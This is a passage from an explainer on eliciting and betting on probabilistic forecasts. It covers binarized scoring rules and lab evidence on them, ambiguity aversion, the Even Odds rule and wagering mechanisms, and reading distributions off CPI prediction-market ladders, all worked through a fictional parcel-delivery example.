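The other solution keeps the scoring rule but pays the score in lottery tickets. Smith, who proposed separate buying and selling prices, elaborated this idea in the same year, 1961. In Ann's first table, the payments of $96 and $36 for a report of 80% become a 96% and a 36% chance of a single prize. Her overall chance of winning is then

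0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%,

which is higher than for any other report. Her square-root utility no longer matters, because she wants the highest chance of winning whatever the prize is worth to her. Sandroni and Shmaya point out that the same conversion works for any proper scoring rule.

The method also avoids the impossibility proof, because its payment depends partly on a random draw. The proof applies only to payments determined entirely by the report and the outcome. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui gave the method its usual name in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). In their version, the forecaster wins if the squared error is smaller than a random number between 0 and 1.

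Wilson and Vespa's *Paired-Uniform Scoring* describes a way to run it without mentioning squares. The computer draws two numbers between 0 and 100. If the parcel is quick, Ann wins when her report is above at least one of them. If the parcel is slow, she wins when her report is below at least one. Suppose she reports 80%. The chance that both draws exceed 80 is 0.2² = 4%, so she wins 96% of the time if the parcel is quick. The chance that both are below 80 is 0.8² = 64%, so she wins 36% of the time if it is slow. An interviewer can run the same test on a doorstep with two ten-sided dice, if the respondent answers in steps of ten percentage points.

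Lottery tickets also work for forecasts of quantities. Schlag and van der Weele divide the squared error by the largest it could be and use the result as the forecaster's chance of losing. Ann's parcel takes between 2 and 10 days, so the largest squared error is 64. If she reports her mean of 4.3 days, her chance of winning is 1 − 8.61/64 = 86.5%. If she reports her median of 3, it is 83.9%. Unlike a linear contract, this method can't leave a nervous forecaster with a large loss.

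### What people do in the laboratory

In theory, then, the binarized rule is better than the Brier score, and the first experiments supported this. Hossain and Okui found that their subjects' reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule than under the Brier score. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result using different subjects for each rule.

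Danz and colleagues then tested the binarized rule by changing only what people knew about it. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and asked how likely it was that the urn was red. Anyone who wanted the best chance at the $8 prize only had to repeat the number. Each treatment had about 60 students and ten rounds. All the students read that honest answers gave the best chance of winning.

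| What the students knew about the payment | Wrong answers, all rounds | Wrong answers when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A short description without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Knowing the incentives nearly doubled the error rate. In the first treatment, wrong answers missed by 17 percentage points on average, and when the chance wasn't 50%, more than half of them lay between the truth and 50%. In a further treatment, students started without the numbers and saw their chance of winning after each round. Their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

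Aversion to risk doesn't explain this. The students' choices between gambles didn't predict who would give wrong answers. Several of them wrote afterwards that they stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Moving an honest answer of 80% to 70% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the less likely urn was picked, and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if the likelier one was. That looks like a good trade to anyone who doesn't weight the two cases by their chances, and it lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents. When Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and let people choose directly among the pairs of chances, a large majority didn't choose the best pair.

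An experimenter who only wants average beliefs might tolerate such errors, but these errors can also hide real differences. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition with 142 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who estimated their chances of having won a four-person arithmetic contest. Without the numbers, women put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower than men with the same scores, as in the original study. With the numbers, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance.

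*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyzed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the pull toward 50%. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a plan to ask people about outcomes in the UK National Lottery, where the true chances are known, which may provide a check on new data.

The random urn has done somewhat better. Healy reports an experiment in which Charles Holt and Angela Smith showed people evidence and compared their answers with the probabilities that followed from it. The list of choices produced the closest answers, a version that described a random draw came second, and both were more accurate than a binarized quadratic score.

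The advantage shrinks online. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon) found that people had the most trouble understanding the random urn, and that on average neither method was more accurate than a flat fee. The later *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the binarized rule and, to a lesser extent, the random urn led to larger errors than plain asking. People who were good at reasoning about probabilities made smaller errors with the urn, but not with the binarized rule.

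Stated beliefs can be judged by how well they predict behaviour as well as by their accuracy. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, compared plain asking with five incentive methods in a two-player game. Plain asking was as accurate as the incentive methods, but beliefs elicited with incentives better predicted what people went on to do. This is some evidence for Ramsey's view that the beliefs worth measuring are the ones people act on. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, reviewed the literature and concluded that complicated methods can bias answers as seriously as plain asking does.

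On this evidence, an experimenter who does pay people to report their beliefs would do best to use a list of choices and leave out tables of winning chances. The experimenter needn't keep the payment rule secret, because the Pittsburgh students who read a short description of it did almost as well as those who read none.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Another approach is to let people distort their reports, and then undo the distortion. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, presented an early version. They developed it with Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009). The experimenter first pays a person by a quadratic score for reporting on events whose chances are known. If the person has Ann's square-root utility, the answers look like this:

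| Known chance | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 50% | 58% | 65% | 74% | 83% |

The experimenter then asks about events whose chances nobody knows, such as whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861 (the study's *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*). If a person reports 74% for the snow, they believe the probability is 80%, because they also report 74% when the known chance is 80%.

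The correction doesn't depend on why people shade their reports, so it would also undo the habits that Danz and colleagues found, as long as a person shades reports of known and unknown chances in the same way. But every subject has to answer a long series of extra questions.

The correction can make a forecaster's probabilities add up. Suppose Ann reports separately on each of her four delivery times. She gives two of them a 30% chance each and the other two 20% each, but she reports 35% and 26%, so her four reports add up to 122%. Using the table to convert them back to her beliefs brings the total to 100%. Trautmann and van de Kuilen found that correcting scoring-rule reports for risk aversion made them add up better.

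Andersen and colleagues corrected their bookmaker bets differently. They gave the same people choices between gambles with known chances, estimated their attitudes to risk from those choices, and worked out which beliefs would best explain the bets. The events included Donald Rumsfeld resigning as US defense secretary by the end of 2006 and Brazil winning that year's soccer World Cup. The researchers call the resulting beliefs fragile because the estimates changed with the theory of choice they assumed. An urn comparison removes the effect of utility without such a theory.

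### Disliking unknown odds

But the urn introduces another difficulty. Ann knows how many red balls it holds, but nobody can tell her the exact chance of a customs delay. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think the first is more likely to win. Economists call this **ambiguity aversion**.

Suppose Ann's sister Beth puts the chance of a delivery within 4 days somewhere between 70% and 90%, and judges every bet by the lowest chance in her range. She matches a quick delivery with 70 red balls. Her range for a slow delivery is 10% to 30%, so she matches that with 10. The two matching chances add up to 80%, though one of the two events is certain to happen.

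Beth isn't being incoherent, because these numbers work like the separate buying prices of someone with a vague belief.

The binarized rule hides Beth's caution. Any report above 50% gives her a better chance of winning if the parcel is quick than if it is slow, so she worries that the chance of a quick delivery is only 70%, and her best report is 70%. Asked about a slow delivery, she worries that its chance is as high as 30% and reports 30%. Her answers add up to 100%, like Ann's, so the experimenter would conclude that she believes the chance of a quick delivery is exactly 70%. The correction table can't correct for her caution either, because it is based on events with known chances, where she has no reason to be cautious.

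| Event | Beth's range | Matching urn | Binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days or less | 70% to 90% | 70% | 70% |
| More than 4 days | 10% to 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Total | | 80% | 100% |

Dislike of unknown odds can't explain the errors at Pittsburgh, where the students knew the chance that the computer had picked each urn.

An exact belief alone can't explain a total below 100%, but the total doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from vagueness and how much from dislike of that vagueness. Someone with a range of 75% to 85% who always assumes the worst would match the two events with 75 and 15 red balls. So would someone with a range of 70% to 90% who puts three quarters of the weight on the worse end, since 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 90 = 75 and 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill designed a partly unknown urn that can be used to distinguish these two people.

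## Two forecasters who disagree: which payoff shapes give a fair bet

The random-price bet and the urn both need an experimenter who pays for Ann's forecast. Two people who disagree don't need one, because each expects to profit from a bet with the other. Ann's friend Bob, also fictional, is more pessimistic about the parcel than she is.

| Days | Ann's chance | Bob's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 10% |
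| 3 | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 30% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| Median | 3 days | 4 days |
| Mean | 4.3 days | 6 days |

### Three meanings of a fair bet

A ticket that pays $1 if customs stops the parcel is worth $0.20 to Ann and $0.40 to Bob. If she sells it to him at price *z*, she expects to gain *z* − 0.20 and he expects to gain 0.40 − *z*. At any price between $0.20 and $0.40, both expect a profit, and the price only decides how they split the total expected profit of $0.20.

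People mean different things when they call such a bet fair:

- A price is fair to one person if that person expects zero gain at it. This is de Finetti's fair price, and Ann's differs from Bob's.
- An **equal-gain bet** is fair between two people, because each expects the same profit by their own beliefs.
- A method of arranging bets is **strategy-proof** if nobody can expect more by misstating a belief.

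*Even Odds* (Garrabrant, 2014) describes a speaker at a meetup who is 99% sure of a claim that a listener thinks is 67% likely. Each has $25. The speaker proposes that the listener set the odds and the speaker pick the side. The listener refuses, because the only safe odds are those that match 67%. At those odds, the listener expects to gain nothing, while the speaker expects to gain 32 cents on every ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.

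The speaker then suggests averaging the two probabilities and betting as much as possible at those odds. This equalizes the expected gains because, if Ann's probability is *p* and Bob's is *q*, *z* − *p* = *q* − *z* when *z* = (*p* + *q*)/2, which is $0.30 here. If neither will risk more than $100, Ann can sell about 143 tickets at that price, and she and Bob each expect to gain $14.29.

But Ann does better by pretending to almost agree with Bob. If she claims 39%, the price rises to $0.395, and she can sell 165 tickets for the same $100 of risk. She then expects to make $32.23, while Bob expects to make $0.83. If Bob does the same and claims 21%, Ann's stated probability is now higher than his, so she has to buy and he has to sell. She pays $0.30 for tickets she thinks are worth $0.20, and he sells for $0.30 tickets he thinks are worth $0.40, so both expect to lose.

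### The Even Odds rule

Garrabrant keeps the midpoint price and lets the number of tickets depend on the stated opinions. Suppose Ann says *r*, and let *n*(*r*) be the number of tickets she then sells. She expects to gain

*n*(*r*) × ((*r* + *q*)/2 − *p*).

Honesty can be best for her only if the slope of this expression is zero at *r* = *p*, which means that

*n*′(*p*)(*q* − *p*)/2 + *n*(*p*)/2 = 0.

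Solving for the number of tickets, *n*, gives a constant times *q* − *p*. Repeating the calculation for Bob shows that the constant can't depend on either opinion, so *n* must be proportional to the disagreement. If the constant is 2*d*, nobody can lose more than *d* dollars.

There is an easier way to settle the same bet. Each person pays the other their own Brier penalty, multiplied by *d*. With *x* equal to 1 if customs stops the parcel and 0 if it doesn't, Ann's net payment to Bob per dollar of *d* is

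(*x* − *p*)² − (*x* − *q*)² = 2(*q* − *p*)(*x* − (*p* + *q*)/2).

The right-hand side is what Bob makes by buying 2(*q* − *p*) tickets at the midpoint price. The left-hand side shows why neither should lie. Ann can't change Bob's penalty, so she can only minimize her own on average, which she does by reporting her true probability. A reader of Garrabrant's post offered a way to remember the rule: "Each puts in the square of their surprise, then swap."

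With *d* at $100, a customs delay means a penalty of $64 for Ann and $36 for Bob, so she pays him $28. If there is no delay, her penalty is $4 and his is $16, so he pays her $12. In effect, Bob has bought 40 tickets from Ann at $0.30 each. Ann expects to gain 0.8 × $12 − 0.2 × $28 = $4, and Bob expects to gain 0.4 × $28 − 0.6 × $12 = $4. In general, each expects to gain *d*(*p* − *q*)².

| Ann says | Price | Tickets | Ann expects | Bob expects |
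|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.20 | 80 | $0 | $16.00 |
| 10% | $0.25 | 60 | $3.00 | $9.00 |
| 20% | $0.30 | 40 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 30% | $0.35 | 20 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| 39% | $0.395 | 2 | $0.39 | $0.01 |

Moving toward Bob's opinion still gets Ann a better price, but the number of tickets shrinks faster than the price improves.

Ann should also be honest with the man from the depot, who knows the outcome. His penalty is always zero, so she pays only her own, which she expects to be smallest if she says 20%. Even then she expects to lose $16 to him, so she should turn the bet down if she suspects he knows.

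### The same bet as many small ones

Ann and Bob can also reach the same bet without algebra. They imagine 200 tickets, with prices spread evenly from $0 to $1, and each says which they would buy and which they would sell. Both want to sell the tickets priced above $0.40 and buy those priced below $0.20, so they don't trade those. Bob buys the 40 tickets in between from Ann, at an average price of $0.30, as before.

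Honesty is best for the same reasons as in the random-price bet, with Bob replacing the experimenter. The experimenter needed a budget because the bet required trading at every price, even where the two of them agreed, whereas Bob trades only where he disagrees with Ann.

### Small stakes and the temptation to raise them

A rule that rewards honest answers can leave possible gains unused. Under the Even Odds rule Ann and Bob each expect $4, though an honest bet at the same price with $100 at risk would give each of them an expected $14.29. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Wei Dai pointed out that the two people in the story were each ready to bet $25 but put up only $13.28 and $2.72. Garrabrant replied that designers of such rules often have to choose between getting honest answers and capturing every possible gain. Freeman and Pennock's *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus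 Wagering Mechanism* studies a betting pool that leaves no trade undone that would help someone and hurt nobody, but does not always reward honesty.

A commenter who tried the rule in a betting thread reported that two prominent users gave it up because their bets came out much smaller than they had expected. The commenter then set *d* so that a bettor's largest possible loss would equal the maximum they had declared. This makes the bets bigger, but it gives bettors a reason to lie again, because *d* now depends on the stated probability. With a declared maximum of $100, if Ann states her true 20%, *d* is $156.25 and she expects to gain $6.25. If she says 25%, *d* rises to $177.78 and she expects to gain $6.67.

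Agreeing to raise the stakes afterwards does more damage. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* gives an example. Ann says 30%, and the rule gives her 20 tickets at $0.35, with $13 at risk. She calls the amounts silly and suggests scaling up the bet. If she had been honest, she would have risked $28 and expected to make $4. If Bob agrees to multiply the bet until she is risking $28, she expects $6.46. Bob still expects to make $2.15, so the proposal looks harmless to him.

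The post recommends fixing the maximum before anyone mentions a probability and keeping it the same for every bet. The maximum should be about four times what a person would normally want to win or lose, because typical disagreements put only about a quarter of it at risk.

People compare bets by their odds. In the post's survey, 34 people were asked to choose between two bets on an event they thought 80% likely. Tom asked for $3 for every $2 he put up, and Ophelia asked for $3 for every $1, but the size of each bet was secret. Eighteen people chose Tom, none chose Ophelia, and eleven suspected a trick. Only five correctly said that nobody can tell which bet is better. Ophelia's bet is worth more if the stake she asks for is over five times the stake Tom asks for. At $36 against her $12, her bet is worth $2.40 on average, while Tom's at $6 against his $4 is worth $2.

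Wei Dai also pointed out that after an Even Odds bet, both people still have money and know that they disagree, so they can bet again. Someone who foresees the second bet has a reason to misreport their belief in the first. The rule is therefore strategy-proof only if they bet just once.

### Logarithmic penalties and rare events

Ann and Bob could swap penalties under any other proper scoring rule and still have reason to be honest, but they generally wouldn't expect equal gains. Suppose they use the logarithmic score at $100 a point. If customs stops the parcel, Ann's penalty is $160.94 and Bob's is $91.63, so she pays him $69.31. If it doesn't, he pays her $28.77. She expects to gain $9.15 and he expects to gain $10.46. If their probabilities were 1% and 10%, their expected gains would differ more, at $7.13 and $14.45.

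In any such swap, Ann's expected gain equals the extra penalty she would expect from reporting Bob's probability instead of her own, and Bob's equals the extra penalty he would expect from reporting hers. Under the Brier score, both gains equal the squared difference between their probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, someone who believes 40% and reports 20% expects a larger extra penalty than someone who believes 20% and reports 40%. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, credits Savage with proving that, for an event that either happens or doesn't, only the quadratic (Brier) rule makes the two gains equal for every pair of probabilities. Selten extended the result to more than two outcomes.

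That choice has a drawback with rare events. In the blog post *How to Construct Bets*, two friends put an event at 0.5% and 1.5%. The equal-gain price is 1%, so the more worried friend wins $99 if the event happens and loses $1 if it doesn't, and each expects to gain $0.50. The Even Odds rule with a $100 maximum reduces each friend's expected gain to one cent. Friends at 49.5% and 50.5% would also expect one cent each, although one friend in the first pair thinks the event three times as likely as the other does. For the first pair to expect $5 each, the maximum would have to be $50,000, and the calmer friend would have to risk $990.

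*Is there a nice way to bet on large-evidence, small-probability differences?* asks for a better bet. One reply doubts that a bet on the logarithm of the odds can be zero-sum. A swap in which each friend pays the other their own logarithmic penalty comes close, since whatever one pays the other receives. At $100 per point of penalty, friends at 0.5% and 1.5% expect to gain $0.46 and $0.65, while friends at 49.5% and 50.5% expect only $0.02 each. But the first pair's expected gains are unequal, the friend at 0.5% risks about $110 to win $1, and anyone who says 0% risks an unlimited loss.

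At long odds, as with a linear contract, the bettor with the better forecast may still lose most of the time. *How to Construct Bets* therefore advises people who rarely bet to look for questions where one side thinks the event is likely and the other thinks it is unlikely.

### Bets on the number of days

The midpoint rule works for any payoff. Ann and Bob expect equal gains if the price is halfway between what the ticket is worth to each of them. For a linear contract that pays $1 per day, those values are their mean forecasts, 4.3 days for Ann and 6 for Bob, so the price is $5.15. Bob buys and expects to gain 6 − 5.15 = $0.85, and Ann sells and expects to gain 5.15 − 4.3 = $0.85. *Making Markets Over Beliefs* likewise recommends trading at the average of the two best guesses in a bet on someone's height.

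A contract of fixed size again rewards misstating a forecast. If Bob claims a mean of 4.4, the price drops to 4.35 and he expects to gain $1.65. The fix is the same as for an event: each pays the other $1 times the square of their own error in days. This is equivalent to trading 3.4 linear contracts at 5.15, and each expects to gain 1.7² = $2.89. Ann would owe Bob $16.49 after a customs delay, so bettors who want less risk can agree on a smaller sum per squared day.

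The obvious threshold for an even-money step bet is 3.5 days, halfway between the medians. Bob bets $1 on "over". He gives it a 70% chance, so he expects to gain $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40. Ann gives "under" a 60% chance, so she expects to gain only $0.60 − $0.40 = $0.20. They would end up with the same bet if each stated a median and paid the other $1 for each day it was off. This swap gives both a reason to state their true medians, but it doesn't split the expected gains equally.

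Equal gains need different odds. Suppose "over" wins *a* dollars or loses *b*, and let *F* be Ann's chance, and *G* Bob's, that the parcel takes no longer than the threshold. Bob expects *a*(1 − *G*) − *bG* from "over", and Ann expects *bF* − *a*(1 − *F*) from "under". The two are equal when

*a*/(*a* + *b*) = (*F* + *G*)/2.

An even-money bet is therefore an equal-gain bet only if *F* and *G* add up to 100%, which they do only at a median of the average of the two distributions. At 3.5 days the sum is 60% + 30% = 90%. No threshold between possible delivery times gives exactly 100%, so Ann and Bob must adjust the odds to make an equal-gain bet.

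| Threshold | *F* | *G* | "Over" wins | "Over" loses | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 30% | 10% | $0.40 | $1.60 | $0.20 |
| 3.5 days | 60% | 30% | $0.90 | $1.10 | $0.30 |
| 5 days | 80% | 60% | $1.40 | $0.60 | $0.20 |

Each person's gain is half the gap between *F* and *G*, times the total stake of $2. The linear contract adds up these gaps over every threshold. The gap is 0.2 between 2 and 3 days, 0.3 between 3 and 4 days, and 0.2 for each of the remaining six days. The total is 1.7 days, which is the difference between the means.

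### Betting on whole distributions

Two people can disagree a great deal and still have the same mean. Someone who gives 95% to 4 days and 5% to 10 days has a mean of 4.3, like Ann, so a linear contract gives the two of them nothing to bet on. A ticket on "exactly 4 days" is worth $0.20 to Ann and $0.95 to the other person. If Ann sells it to them for $0.575, each expects to gain $0.375.

Elicit, a forecasting tool built by the research organization Ought, searches for such disagreements. Each person draws a distribution, and the tool looks for the interval of a set width where their probabilities differ most. It then proposes a bet on that interval at the average of their two probabilities. *Betting Thread* (Amandango, 2020) gives an example based on forecasts of Joe Biden's electoral votes by the website 538 and *The Economist*. If the result fell between 290.5 and 398.1, 538 would pay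 *The Economist* $35.98, and otherwise *The Economist* would pay 538 $64.02. The average probability for the interval was therefore about 64%. Biden won 306 votes, so *The Economist* would have won the bet.

These bets give both people the same expected gain, but the stakes always add up to $100 however much the two disagree, so they reward shading a forecast toward the other person's. In another bet from the tool, one person gave an interval 8% and the other gave it 18%, and each expected to gain $5. If the second person had claimed 10% and the tool had kept the same interval, that person would have expected to gain $9.

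A dollar may also be worth more if one side wins than if the other does. In the same thread, Daniel Kokotajlo offered to bet on when a technology would arrive, but asked for small stakes because money probably wouldn't matter much if Kokotajlo won. Kokotajlo also worried that people who bet on a late date would become reluctant to change their minds.

Ann and Bob can bet on their entire distributions and still have a reason to be honest if they swap continuous ranked probability scores, which amounts to an Even Odds bet at every threshold. At $1 a point, each expects to win the sum of the squared gaps between their cumulative distributions over all the thresholds, which is 0.2² + 0.3² + 6 × 0.2² = $0.37. The table compares Bob's payoffs from the different bets.

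| Bet | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 10 days | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear contract at 5.15 | −$3.15 | −$2.15 | −$1.15 | +$4.85 | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| Even-money step at 3.5 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | +$1.00 | +$1.00 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Step at 3.5, adjusted odds | −$1.10 | −$1.10 | +$0.90 | +$0.90 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Swap of whole distributions | −$1.37 | −$0.97 | −$0.37 | +$2.03 | $0.37 | $0.37 |

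Of these four bets, only the last is an equal-gain bet that also gives both people a reason to state their true beliefs.

### More than two bettors

A third person, Cora, gives a customs delay a 60% chance. The simplest way to include her is to let every pair make an Even Odds bet. Kilgour and Gerchak's 2004 rule does this by paying each person their own score minus the average score of the others. However, Ann can exploit the rule by entering twice under different names. With Bob and Cora in the game, this raises her stake, and so her expected profit, by a third.

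Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, close the loophole by having each person put down a wager along with a probability. Person *i* wagers *wᵢ*, and the wagers add up to *W*. Once the outcome is known, person *i* receives from each other person *j*

(*wᵢwⱼ*/*W*) × (*j*'s Brier penalty − *i*'s Brier penalty).

Each pair of forecasters makes an Even Odds bet whose size depends on their wagers. The payments add up to zero, and nobody can lose more than they wagered. Splitting a wager between two names doesn't change anyone's total payment.

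Lambert and colleagues built the rule from the betting pools at racetracks, where those who backed the winner share all the money. The best choice there depends on how much other people have bet on each outcome. Scaling the payments by the winners' share of the pool removes that dependence, but people still reveal only which outcome they think is more likely. Using a Brier score instead of scoring them as right or wrong gets them to reveal a probability.

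Their main theorem is that this is essentially the only rule with five properties:

- It treats everyone alike.
- A person's expected share rises as their forecast gets closer to the true probability.
- It falls as anyone else's forecast gets closer.
- People with the same forecast can merge or split their wagers without affecting others.
- Multiplying every wager by the same number leaves the shares unchanged.

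The theorem assumes that payments vary smoothly with the forecasts. It leaves one constant free, which sets how much of the wagers is at risk.

Under the second property, only the distance from the truth matters, so a forecast 10 points too high must be penalized as much as one 10 points too low. In Schervish's formula, this forces the weight to be the same at every price, which gives the Brier score. Lambert and colleagues say that a weaker version of the property, which only rewards moving all the way to the truth, would allow other proper scoring rules.

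If Ann, Bob and Cora wager $30 each, the results are as follows.

| | Says | If customs stops it | If not | Expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | −$7.60 | +$4.40 | $2.00 |
| Bob | 40% | +$0.80 | +$0.80 | $0.80 |
| Cora | 60% | +$6.80 | −$5.20 | $2.00 |

A commenter on Garrabrant's post claimed that everyone in a group would expect the same payment under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule with a quadratic score. This is true only for two people. In a larger group, every pair has a bet from which both people expect the same gain, but each person's total expected gain across their bets differs.

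Bob makes 80 cents whatever happens, simply because his forecast lies between Ann's and Cora's. Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that anyone whose forecast falls in a certain range between the others' gets a guaranteed profit. They suggest that whoever runs the bets could redesign the rule and keep this money.

Under this rule, honest reporting is strictly best only for people who don't learn from each other's bets. Lambert and colleagues give an example in which one player has no information and believes the probability of yes is 50%. Another player joins only after getting proof that the answer is no. The pool is then larger and slightly more of the uninformed player's money is at risk, so the uninformed player reports about 49%. The distortion shrinks as the number of bettors grows.

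In most cases a bettor should wager either the maximum or as little as possible, so the wager doesn't show how large an advantage the bettor expects. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, change the payment to *w*(*A* − *cw*), where *w* is the wager, *A* is the bettor's score minus a baseline that depends only on the others, and *c* is a fixed charge. The best wager is then the expected value of *A* divided by 2*c*, so it grows in proportion to the advantage the bettor expects. Honesty is best even for bettors who learn from each other. The payments no longer add up to zero, so the organizer may have to cover a limited loss. They used the rule to combine the predictions of several language models, weighting each prediction by the model's wager. The combined predictions were about as good as those from methods that train the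 weights centrally.

Many contests have one prize and no wagers, and giving the prize to the best score rewards exaggeration. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) imagine two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both are honest, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects to win with a 20% chance. If the other stays honest, the 80% forecaster can raise that chance to 80% by claiming more than 90%. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said in an interview that their entry relied on a model of what competitors would submit.

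Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without a random draw can always make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning depends on how far their score is above or below the others' average. For Ann and Bob, Ann's chance of the prize is 36% if customs stops the parcel and 56% if it doesn't. She thinks her overall chance is 0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 56% = 52%, and Bob also thinks his is 52%. As with the binarized rule, attitudes to risk don't matter. If there are many independent events, the organizers can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of getting the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

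## Prediction markets: a ladder of yes-no contracts on one number

Ann and Bob could bet because they knew each other and disagreed about the same parcel. A **prediction market** is an exchange where strangers make such bets by trading contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When the contracts are about a number, the exchange usually lists one for each of several thresholds, and together they form a **ladder**.

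For several years, traders have used such ladders to bet on US inflation, measured as the rise in the Consumer Price Index (CPI) over the past twelve months. The government publishes this figure every month, rounded to a tenth of a percentage point.

### Reading a distribution off the prices

*Only a 20% Chance of A Hotter-Than-Expected CPI Tomorrow Morning* (Torres, 2026) listed the prices on Interactive Brokers' prediction market on September 10, 2026, the day before the August inflation figure came out. A contract that would pay if inflation was above 3.2% cost $0.90. The contracts for above 3.3%, 3.4% and 3.5% cost $0.63, $0.20 and $0.07.

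If we treat each price as a probability, subtracting neighboring prices gives the chance of each outcome. Inflation of exactly 3.4% is above 3.3% but not above 3.4%, so its chance is 0.63 − 0.20 = 43%.

| August inflation | Calculation | Chance | Chance × inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% or less | 1 − 0.90 | 10% | 0.320 |
| 3.3% | 0.90 − 0.63 | 27% | 0.891 |
| 3.4% | 0.63 − 0.20 | 43% | 1.462 |
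| 3.5% | 0.20 − 0.07 | 13% | 0.455 |
| 3.6% or more | 0.07 | 7% | 0.252 |
| Total | | 100% | 3.380 |

The mean is 3.38% and the median is 3.4%. The mean can be calculated more quickly because the four contracts work like Ann's stack of tickets. One of each costs $1.80 in total and pays $1 for every tenth of a point above 3.2%, up to $4. The $1.80 price therefore corresponds to a mean 1.8 tenths of a point above 3.2%, which is 3.2 + 0.18 = 3.38%.

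The calculation counts "3.6% or more" as exactly 3.6%. Using 3.8% instead, the highest of the 53 forecasts in a Reuters poll of economists, would raise the mean to 3.39%. Torres's prices are also the highest bids, so someone buying immediately would have paid a little more. On Kalshi, the largest regulated prediction market in the US, the gap between buying and selling prices on economic contracts is about two cents near $0.50 and five cents at the extremes, according to *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026). Adding two cents to all four prices would raise the mean by less than 0.01 of a point.

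A change in one contract's price affects the shape of the distribution more than its mean. Torres thought the 3.4% contract was worth about $0.40. Changing only that price to $0.40 would move 20 percentage points of probability from 3.4% to 3.5%, but would raise the mean only to 3.40%.

The official figure, in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), was 3.4%.

### When the prices are out of order

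The contracts on a ladder trade separately, so their prices can be inconsistent. Robinhood's *Inflation in August 2026 (CPI YoY)*, a trading page for the same figure, showed "above 3.0%" at 84 cents and "above 3.2%" at 85 cents. Inflation above 3.2% is also above 3.0%, so these prices are incoherent in de Finetti's sense. Someone who bought the first contract and sold the second would gain a cent immediately, could not lose money, and would make another dollar if inflation was 3.1% or 3.2%.

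A trader may be unable to collect that profit, because a displayed price can be hours old and trading immediately means paying the gap between buying and selling prices, plus fees. Anyone reading a distribution off the ladder still has to correct the 84 − 85 = −1% chance.

Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, start from the most likely outcome and work outward, so that a stale price at the edge can't distort the middle. On the Robinhood ladder, their method keeps the 85-cent price and raises the 84-cent price to match.

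| August inflation | Unadjusted | Negative set to zero | Outward from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% or less | 16% | 15.8% | 15% |
| 3.1% or 3.2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.3% | 28% | 27.7% | 28% |
| 3.4% | 37% | 36.6% | 37% |
| 3.5% | 10% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 3.6% or more | 10% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Mean | 3.34% | 3.34% | 3.34% |

The choice of repair hardly matters here. It is a bigger problem when the ladder's thresholds miss most of the probability. At one point Robinhood's *Inflation in September 2026 (CPI YoY)* showed prices of 53, 54, 51, 41 and 42 cents for thresholds from 4.5% to 4.9%. Two pairs are out of order, but the repair is again small. After the repair, 46% of the probability lies at 4.5% or less and 41% at 5.0% or more. The mean is 4.74% if we count the top group as 5.0%, and 4.95% if we count it as 5.5%.

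### Many opponents at once

Every contract on an exchange has a buyer and a seller, and the exchange takes neither side. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) divides Kalshi's traders into makers, who post offers and wait, and takers, who accept them.

A market maker who offers both to buy and to sell is like de Finetti's forecaster, with everyone in the market as a possible opponent. The maker can't tailor the price to one opponent's opinion, and if the price is bad, whoever notices first will soon trade against it. But the maker may quote separate prices for buying and selling, limit the number of contracts and withdraw the offer at any time, none of which de Finetti allowed.

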